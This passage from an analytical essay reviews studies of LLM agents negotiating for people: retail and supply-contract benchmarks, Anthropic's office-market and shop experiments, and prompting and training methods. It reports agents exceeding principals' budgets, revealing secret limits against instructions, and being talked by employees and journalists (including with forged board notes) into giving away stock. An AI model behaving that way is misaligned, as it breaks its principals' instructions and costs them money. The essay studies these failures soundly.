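Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than R1 did, and weak sellers charged 7 to 14 percent less. These figures are differences in price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of the study, describes the 14 percent as lost profit, but profit must fall by a larger percentage because the seller's costs stay the same. Suppose an item costs the seller $700 and would sell for $940 between two strong agents. A price 14 percent lower is about $808, which cuts the profit from $240 to about $108, or by more than half.

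Sellers lost more than buyers partly because the price had more room to fall than to rise. Two R1 agents settled 6 percent below the retail price, so a buyer that paid full retail would have paid only about 6.5 percent more than R1 did. A seller could drop to the wholesale cost. The average prices also mostly reflect real estate, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, but it closed fewer deals than average as a seller and didn't earn the largest total profit. GPT-4.1 did, earning 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, which closed more deals than average but at very thin margins.

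These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the general pattern held within one model family. When Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger versions tended to get better terms in both roles.

### Going over budget

The prompts also told buyers never to exceed their budget and sellers never to sell below cost. One of the five budgets was 20 percent below the wholesale cost, so those negotiations should have ended without a deal. The table shows how often six of the nine models broke these rules across all budgets.

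| Model | Over budget as buyer | Below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The weakest bargainers broke the rules most often, but o3, the strongest, went over budget as a buyer several times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

Models exceeded buyers' budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that retailed for $1,000, and the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

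When sellers asked, many buyer agents with generous budgets revealed how much they could spend, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with more to spend got smaller discounts, with averages differing by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets. They conclude that agents bargain less hard when they have more money. But some of this gap comes from the budget limit itself. A buyer that can spend only the wholesale cost must get a large discount or leave without a deal, so its completed deals will tend to have large discounts however hard it bargains.

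### Trading employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a strong and a weak model using goods that people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

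The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

The table compares the effect of the model with the effect of telling an agent to bargain aggressively. The prices are for completed deals.

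| Change | Seller's price | Buyer's price | Chance that an item sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | −$2.45 | +6.6 points* |
| Aggressive instructions | +$0.95* | +$0.56* | +5.2 points* |

*Not statistically significant.

The average item sold for about $20, so having the weaker model cost a person 12 to 13 percent of the price per item, whether buying or selling. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku was. Unlike in the study by Zhu and colleagues, weak buyers lost about as much as weak sellers. One reason may be that second-hand goods have no fixed retail price to limit what a buyer can lose.

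Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence that the model mattered is fairly good, because models were assigned at random, but the evidence that instructions didn't matter is weaker. Judging by the reported significance level, the estimated effect of aggressive instructions on what buyers paid has a margin of error of about plus or minus $4, so instructions could have saved buyers as much as the better model did without the experiment detecting it.

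People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounts for most of the difference.

The participants didn't seem to notice which model they had. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people and a difference of a few dollars per item, the survey could have missed a moderate preference.

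Anthropic tested its own models on employees who had volunteered. It sells both models, and the result favors the more expensive one. But Zhu and colleagues tested other companies' models and also found that stronger agents had an advantage, so Anthropic's commercial interest probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Trading books

In September, Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with each other to find everyone a book they would enjoy.

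Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agents understood their principals. An agent's ranking agreed with its principal's for 61 percent of the pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their own principals, not because they traded badly. An agent can therefore serve its principal poorly even when nobody takes advantage of it.

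The researchers then replayed every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Although the company was still testing its own models, this is better evidence than the earlier experiment provided, because the researchers changed the instructions themselves and kept the people and books the same.

Instructions may matter more in other settings. In MIT's negotiation competition, agents with warmer or more dominant instructions got different results. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends partly on how much each varies. The gap between a company's best and smallest models is wide, while colleagues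 trading in an office may not ask for truly ruthless tactics.

### Strength depends on the opponent

Bargaining strength is not a single scale, though comparing Opus with Haiku, or R1 with GPT-3.5, makes it look like one. Liang and Xu's study shows this with 1,440 supply-contract negotiations between the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept an average of 27 percent of the surplus, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. In a high-demand contract with $2,160 to divide, that difference would be worth about $450.

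Qwen3-Max did better in other respects. In self-play, its contracts created 98.7 percent of the largest possible surplus before discounting, and it was a tougher buyer against Gemini than GPT-5.2 was. A firm might be pleased with it for purchasing but would give away most of the gains if it used the model for sales.

The same agent can also do well or badly depending on its opponent. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 43 percent of the surplus against Gemini and, judging from the averages, about two thirds against Qwen3-Max. Testing it against only one of them would be a poor guide to how it would do against the other.

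Among one company's models, capability predicted results better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. With the same replacement on the selling side, the seller lost roughly 16 percent of the average surplus, so using the weaker model hurt sellers more than buyers, as in the retail negotiations.

### Low offers and stonewalling

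A strong opponent may get good terms without trying to exploit anyone. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test deliberate pressure. In this benchmark, an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The agent knows the worst terms the person will accept, which offers it may accept without asking, and which facts it should keep private. Its opponent is a program with fixed rules, and each situation comes in seven versions that differ only in the program's tactics.

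A negotiation counts as a success if the agent keeps its principal's secrets and either gets a deal the principal has authorized or makes no deal when none would be acceptable. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, with reasoning off or set low in models that had it. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92 percent of negotiations, although its author wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked.

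The table shows how five of the tactics changed the average success rate. The changes come from unrounded figures.

| What the other side does | Average success rate | Change from cooperative version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 38% | – |
| Opens very low and concedes slowly | 30% | −7 points |
| Stonewalls | 29% | −9 points |
| Asks for private information on a pretext | 35% | −3 points |
| Invents a deadline | 37% | 0 |
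| Invents a rule or legal limit | 38% | +1 point |

Low offers reduced the success rate of 16 of the 17 models. Stonewalling had a slightly larger average effect but hurt only 12 models. When the program represented an institution, it stonewalled by claiming that its offer was final and that the agent couldn't escalate. That was never true, but the agents tried to escalate in only 56 percent of these cases. When the program represented another person, its "final" offer was a bluff that it dropped after two firm refusals.

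The payoffs in this benchmark don't shrink over time, so an agent that gave in to stonewalling gained nothing by settling early. It could have kept pushing within its ten turns. But never conceding doesn't work either. When Liu tested a program that did this, the other side walked away in 97 percent of cases.

Verbal pressure alone often did little. False deadlines and invented rules, for example, had no detectable effect. Instructions hidden in the other side's messages did the most damage on average.

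*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024), which introduced the NegotiationArena test platform, found that an agent could raise its payoff against GPT-4 by about 20 percent by pretending to be desperate. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

### Giving away the reservation price

An agent can stay within its principal's limits and still get a poor deal. The most successful model in Liu's benchmark, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, got 32 percent of the gain available to a faithful agent, while the careful program got 70 percent.

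Agents lost money partly by revealing their limits. Depending on the model, they told the other side their reservation price in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. In one negotiation, an internet company offered a customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 but in the same message threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145. The company gave it $145.

To measure how much an agent loses by revealing its reservation price, Liu added one sentence stating that price to the agent's first message and replayed the negotiations with two models. When the agent hadn't revealed the price in the original and both versions ended in a deal, the added sentence lowered the agent's share of the available gain by 30 to 32 percentage points. It also made deals less likely.

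This is close to a worst case, because the program always offers exactly the revealed limit and refuses to move. An agent loses less by revealing a secret if its opponent can't use it, and language model opponents often fail to use such information. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, for example, sellers didn't profit from a list of the buyer's priorities.

### Contracts that lose money

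An agent can sign a bad contract even when nobody is trying to trick it. In Liang and Xu's self-play games, the loss-making contracts came mostly from weaker models without reasoning. Out of roughly 700 contracts in each group, baseline models signed about 134 at a loss (19.2 percent), mid-range models about 4 (0.6 percent) and flagships none.

Flagships could still make this mistake occasionally, even though there were no losses in 720 contracts. If they made it 0.4 percent of the time, a sample of 720 would still contain no cases about one time in twenty. At that rate, a firm that signed 10,000 small contracts would lose money on about 40 of them.

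The rates for the weaker models could also be worse against a hostile opponent. In self-play, both sides had the same weaknesses, and neither was looking for the other's mistakes. A seller who knew that these buyers tend to overpay could ask for too much every time. Liang and Xu didn't match the baseline models against stronger ones, so their results don't show how much more the buyers would lose.

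### A shopkeeper that gave away its stock

People can be more inventive than a scripted opponent. *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in an office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

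Employees persuaded the agent to hand out discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all the shop's customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

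At least one loss came from passing up a good offer rather than from a customer pushing for a better price. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, but the company didn't test this. The agent also lacked some basic tools. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which the company used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item and added another agent as its manager.

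The shop's results improved after the manager arrived, with discounts falling by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts doesn't prove that the agent had become much harder to persuade.

The company then let nearly 70 journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they twice got the agent to cut every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's authority. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

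An agent running a shop is more exposed than one in a single negotiation because every customer can try to trick it, and one success is enough if the trick gets everyone a lower price. If the agent resists 95 percent of attempts and 70 customers each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97 percent, assuming the attempts are independent.

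## Can an agent be made to bargain patiently?

An agent can be made to bargain patiently, but only partly. Sellers usually earned more when their agent's prompt gave a high discount factor, and an agent with the right calculator can play the equilibrium strategy most of the time. But this strategy does badly against opponents who don't follow the theory. Training has so far changed how firmly agents hold out, but it hasn't made them weigh what they lose by waiting.

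### Writing patience into the prompt

A firm's true δ reflects what it really loses by waiting, but the firm can put any δ it likes in its agent's prompt.

If both sides believe the prompt and play the equilibrium, a firm should always overstate its patience. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, lowering the δ in the buyer's prompt from 0.9 to 0.7 halves the buyer's equilibrium share against a patient seller, regardless of what waiting actually costs the buyer.

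To see whether this works with language models, Liang and Xu set one side's δ to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then valued each deal at the principal's true δ:

principal's payoff = profit × (true δ)^(rounds − 1)

For example, a profit of $900 in the third round is worth $729 to a principal with a true δ of 0.9 and $441 to one with a true δ of 0.7, regardless of the prompt. The table shows how many of the nine models earned the most, on average, with each kind of prompt.

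| True δ | Role | Understating | Matching | Overstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0 | 9 | not tested |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 5 | 4 | not tested |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The results for sellers fit the theory. Nearly all of them did best when the prompt gave a δ of 0.9, the highest value in the experiment, whether or not that was their true δ.

The results for buyers are harder to explain. With a true δ of 0.9, GPT-5-mini earned $234 more per negotiation when its prompt gave δ as 0.7, and GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more. Part of the reason may be that agents hardly reacted to the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. Across all models, buyers got the same share with either number but agreed about 0.3 rounds sooner with the lower one. That saves a patient buyer only about 3 percent, too little to account for such large gains. GPT-4o-mini also signed many contracts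 at a loss, so its gain may come from avoiding some of those.

The effect of the prompted δ on buyers' payoffs also depended on who made the first offer. When the seller did, payoffs peaked at a δ of 0.7. When the buyer did, payoffs kept rising up to 0.9 for buyers with low demand but levelled off after 0.7 for buyers with high demand.

The evidence that the prompt affects payoffs is strong, but the evidence favoring any one setting is weaker. Liang and Xu compared the three settings in 36 combinations of model, demand and opener, with 15 negotiations per setting. With a true δ of 0.7, matching was best in 13 combinations for buyers and 11 for sellers, close to the 12 expected by chance. Choosing the best setting for each combination would have raised payoffs by $75 on average for buyers with a true δ of 0.9 and by $18 for sellers. These figures are too high because they come from the same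 negotiations used to choose the settings.

The experiment also made overstating patience easier than it would be in practice, because the other agent read the inflated number in its own prompt and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, an agent's claim that it can wait doesn't prove that it can.

The other side's principal might also respond by doing the same, but its setting never changed in the experiment. If both firms put a δ of 0.99 in their prompts, the equilibrium shares return to about half each. The agents would probably take longer to agree, since they bargained for longer when Liang and Xu removed discounting. Both firms could be worse off than if they had been honest. Liang and Xu leave this case to future work.

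### The person behind the prompt

A prompt can state an agent's discount factor in one line, but the rest of the prompt depends on who writes it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, then compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, although many people using the same model might be expected to get more similar outcomes.

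Some details come from notes that Bronevetsky (2026) posted online about a talk by Imas. The participants' agents bargained over cars, and participants could practise writing prompts first. People bargaining directly most often split the surplus evenly, while the agents' results varied widely. Differences between the prompt writers accounted for 73 percent of the variation, but measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience accounted for only 17 percent. The breakdown in the notes doesn't quite add up, so these figures are only a rough guide.

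Weak prompts tended to set strict limits, such as a minimum price, while good ones described a strategy and the principal's goals. Imas, Lee and Misra call the skill of writing such instructions "machine fluency". Switching to another model reportedly didn't change the results much. Anthropic concluded the opposite from Project Deal, where the model mattered more than the instructions.

A principal's gender also predicted how well their agent did, even though the agent didn't know it. The gender gap was the reverse of the one among people. So a principal's bargaining record may be a poor predictor of how well their agent will bargain.

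### Leaving the arithmetic to a tool

If an agent responds weakly to a discount factor because it can't work out what the number implies, a calculator should help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4o in *STRIDE*. Their system keeps the discount factors and the deadline in a separate memory and gives the model a set of small programs that each do one step of a calculation. The model chooses a program to run, reads the result and repeats this until it has an offer. The system also gives it a worked example of the whole procedure.

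In the main bargaining game, a buyer with a value of 1 and a seller with a cost of 0 take turns naming a price, and the buyer goes first. With three rounds, the buyer also makes the last offer, so the equilibrium price is low. If the buyer's discount factor δ is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.7, backward induction gives a price of 0.14.

The table shows how often two agents using the same method reached the equilibrium.

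| Rounds | Reasoning in words | Writing its own code | Own code, with an example | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 35% | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 50% | 27% | 46% | 91% |
| 9 | 34% | 18% | 27% | 74% |

The model did worse when it wrote its own code than when it reasoned in words. It tried to program backward induction but got parts of it wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that its training text contained few examples of backward induction applied to bargaining.

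The tools also helped in a harder version, in which the seller makes all the offers without knowing the buyer's value. STRIDE reached the equilibrium 69 to 79 percent of the time, while none of the other methods reached it more than half the time.

When agents without tools bargained against agents with them, the agents without tools lost money. As buyers in the three-round game, they paid 0.43 on average when the equilibrium price was 0.22, giving away a fifth of the surplus. In the six-round game, they overpaid by only 0.05.

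Each of these figures comes from only ten randomly drawn games, and GPT-4o is an old model. Some later reasoning models can solve standard bargaining problems without tools, so a calculator would probably help them less. The idea of separating calculation from conversation is still in use, though.

### Estimating the other side's patience

Several entries in the 2026 GLEE competition let a program choose the numbers. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* describes an entry that uses no language model and fills in message templates instead. In Arnold's entry, a program based on Rubinstein's formula picks the offer and a language model writes the accompanying message.

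The formula requires the opponent's discount factor, δ, which is hidden in some games. Arnold's program therefore keeps a list of possible values of δ, with a weight for each. When the opponent makes an offer, the program calculates what a rational player with each δ would have offered and gives more weight to the values whose predicted offers are closest to the actual one.

This failed when opponents weren't rational. In one game, a single erratic offer raised the program's estimate of the opponent's δ from 0.819 to 0.92. If the program's own δ is 0.9, that increase cuts its share under Rubinstein's formula from 69 to 47 percent. The program went from a fair opening to a large concession as a result. Arnold then made the program change its estimate more slowly, which cut the average error after three offers from 0.053 to 0.023 against a simulated rational opponent.

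Better estimates may not have helped much. Arnold ran the entry against 11 kinds of simulated opponent, once with its estimates and once with fixed guesses. The average bargaining score was 0.238 with the estimates and 0.234 without them, a difference well within the noise. The messages hardly mattered in bargaining either. The moral theme the language model chose, such as loyalty or fairness, was only weakly related to whether the opponent accepted. The entry's bargaining rating peaked just below the median of the field.

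### Coaching an agent with a score

Another approach is to tell the agent how to judge a deal and let it find its own way there. The MERIT score of Oh and colleagues has three parts. The first two measure price:

surplus captured = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

price reduction = (first asking price − price) / (first asking price − seller's cost)

The third part measures how closely the product the buyer got resembles the one it wanted. To weight the parts, Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiations and asked which one in each pair was better. The weights that best fitted the answers were nearly equal, at 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10.

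A coached buyer uses the score while it bargains, but it has to guess the seller's cost. In one example, a buyer with a budget of $500 faced an asking price of $550 and guessed from the seller's concessions that the cost was about $400. It then calculated that a price of $450 would capture half of the surplus and two thirds of the possible price reduction. Without coaching, the same model wrote only that it would push a little further and feign disinterest.

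The table shows average results when six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, bought from DeepSeek-V3.2. The fixed schedule is an older method in which a program raises the offer in equal steps from half the buyer's budget to the full budget.

| Method | Score, one product | Deals | Score, several products | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 1.58 | 96% | 1.54 | 92% |
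| Fixed schedule | 1.00 | 36% | 1.11 | 57% |
| Coaching with MERIT | 1.75 | 97% | 1.79 | 96% |

Oh and colleagues coached the agents with the same score they used to mark them, so some improvement is unsurprising. But the deal rate barely changed in these one-product games, so the coached buyers must have got better prices. For the camera in the example, a gain of 0.17 points equals paying about $10 less. In an earlier test against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, the score rose more, from 1.16 to 1.58, but much of that gain came from closing more deals.

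The fixed schedule ignores the opponent, so some sellers quit before the buyer's offer had risen far enough, while others kept talking until time ran out. In the one-product games, the schedule still scored higher than coaching for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although it closed only 67 and 77 percent of their deals, respectively.

Oh and colleagues also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had preferred. The training examples came from one type of market, with opponents from the GPT and Gemini families. The test used all nine markets and the DeepSeek seller. In games with several products, the trained model's score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65 to 93 percent, so this improvement carried over to a new opponent. With a single product, the score rose only from 1.325 to 1.332.

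### Training by imitation and by reward

Bergemann and colleagues, in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two small Qwen3 models (8 and 14 billion parameters) in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned from the results through reinforcement learning. A model played each negotiation eight times, and training made the moves from its better-than-average attempts more likely.

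The reward for each attempt was:

reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Consistency means that an agent does not accept a worse deal than one it has already refused, and does not propose terms worse than those the opponent has already rejected. The last part is 0 if there is no deal.

Bergemann and colleagues then tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which they hadn't faced in training. The table shows the cases with the clearest effects. Surplus shares cover only completed deals, and the last two rows cover items for which no price suited both sides.

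| Result | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus | GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B buyer's share of surplus | o3-mini | 11% | 36% | 12% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 95% | 41% | 96% |
| 8B seller sells at a loss | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller sells at a loss | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

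Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, and the effect carried over to bargaining against o3-mini. It helped most on cheap items, and for the cheapest fifth it raised the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini from 2 to 32 percent. Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of the gain against both opponents.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the training reward. The surplus part of that reward is positive for a profitable deal but zero for both walking away and selling at a loss, so the seller had no reason to prefer walking away to accepting a price below its limit.

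The 14B seller's average earnings per negotiation are its share of the surplus when it makes a deal, multiplied by its deal rate. Before training, it earned about 38 percent of the surplus on average against GPT-4.1. After imitation training, it held out for a larger share but reached a deal in only half of its negotiations, so its average fell to at most 34 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to about 40 percent.

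The same reasoning doesn't work for the 8B buyer, which closed more deals after imitation and earned about 28 percent of the surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement, it would have earned only 20 percent even if it had closed every deal. A model that had learned to maximize its share of the surplus wouldn't have ended up earning less, so something else in the training must have gone wrong too. Possible causes include the other parts of the reward and the use of a single opponent.

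Neither training method teaches patience in Rubinstein's sense, because payoffs in these games don't shrink with delay. An agent could learn to hold out without learning when delay would lose it more than a better deal would gain. To teach that, developers would have to vary the discount factor from game to game and base the reward on the discounted payoff.

### Does equilibrium play pay?

Playing the equilibrium is a best reply only to opponents who do the same. In Srivastava and Aqlan's replays of GLEE competition games, a program that played only the equilibrium scored about 25 percentile points below their final program.

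The equilibrium program can ask for too little. If both players have a δ of 0.9, the game lasts twelve rounds, and the opponent makes the last offer, the program works backward from the last round and opens by asking for 38 percent of the pot and offering 62. Many opponents in the pool would have accepted half, so against them the program gives up 12 percent of the pot that it could have kept.

The equilibrium program can also ask for too much. If its δ is 0.95, the opponent's is 0.8 and there is no last round, Rubinstein's formula gives it 83 percent of the pot. Most opponents in the pool would refuse the remaining 17 percent. The program then loses 5 percent of the pot's value for each round it waits, and it may never get a deal. In the replays, 30 to 34 percent of its games ended without a deal, compared with at most 0.15 percent for the final program.

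Li and colleagues write that their tool guarantees a result at least as good as the equilibrium. Their ten-game averages approximately met that standard, but the tool can't guarantee it in every game, because an opponent can refuse a low final offer and leave both sides with nothing.

The final program still calculates the equilibrium share but adjusts it using what earlier players earned. Removing both this adjustment and the limits on the program's demands lowered its performance by 3 to 4 percentile points. In a separate test on recent games, the limits alone kept about three quarters of the benefit. A firm with few records of its opponents might therefore get most of the gain by avoiding extreme demands, although Srivastava and Aqlan had checked their limits against such records.

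The size of the equilibrium program's loss is uncertain because the replayed opponents don't react to the program. They repeat their offers from the original game, then concede at most another 1.7 percent of the pot. Real opponents might have given in to a player who kept holding out, so the replays may overstate the loss. But real opponents can also walk away, and leaving that out makes the loss look smaller. In games where the records determined every move by the opponent, the program still lost 5 to 8 points.

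One of the final program's rules is close to what theory recommends. If its δ is 0.97 or more, so that delay reduces its payoff very little, the program refuses early offers that would leave it with less than the median earlier player got. This rule added 2 to 3 percentile points in the replays. Srivastava and Aqlan had first applied it to less patient positions too, but it lowered results by 18 to 31 points in games with a δ between 0.90 and 0.95, even though those values still sound patient.

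### Holding out when rivals are waiting

In a market, a bargainer who holds out can also lose the customer to a competitor. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament built around this problem, in which simulated carriers and shippers bargain over freight prices. Every carrier talks to every shipper at the same time, for up to twelve turns. A matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier and carriers the shipper who pays most.

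Nine programs played both roles. Some followed fixed rules, and others searched for the best offer, optimized an offer's expected value, imitated a stronger program or used reinforcement learning. The table shows how often four of them found a match as carriers, and how far their average price was above or below the normal price for the route. A carrier without a match counts as zero.

| Carrier program | Balanced market | Few carriers | Few shippers |
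|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, trained without rivals | 62%, +$90 | 84%, +$142 | 16%, +$41 |
| Reinforcement, trained with rivals | 92%, +$29 | 93%, +$36 | 92%, +$36 |
| Optimization | 80%, +$84 | 91%, +$114 | 69%, +$64 |
| Fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The program trained without rivals had learned to hold out for a high price, which worked very well when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it earned about $250 per match but was matched only 16 percent of the time. Its training had never included a shipper who agreed to a price and then chose a cheaper carrier.

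Training with rivals solved that problem but created another. As a shipper, the second program opened close to the highest price it could pay, and the other side accepted immediately. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this to an input meant to show how the program's other negotiations were going. The input never changed during training, so the program couldn't learn to use it.

The team also entered nine open-weight language models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They competed with three programs on their own side of the market: the optimizer, the best imitator and the one with fixed rules. Against the optimizer and the imitator, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Llama 3.3 70B was the strongest language model. As a shipper, it earned $1,264 on average, compared with $1,118 to $1,163 for the three programs, but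 the difference could be due to chance. As a carrier, it earned $25, while the two best programs earned $64 and $69.

These models are much weaker than current ones. They also received only their price limits and the history of offers, while the team had designed the other programs for this market. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match less than 3 percent of the time because it usually took longer than the 90-second limit to answer on the team's single graphics card.
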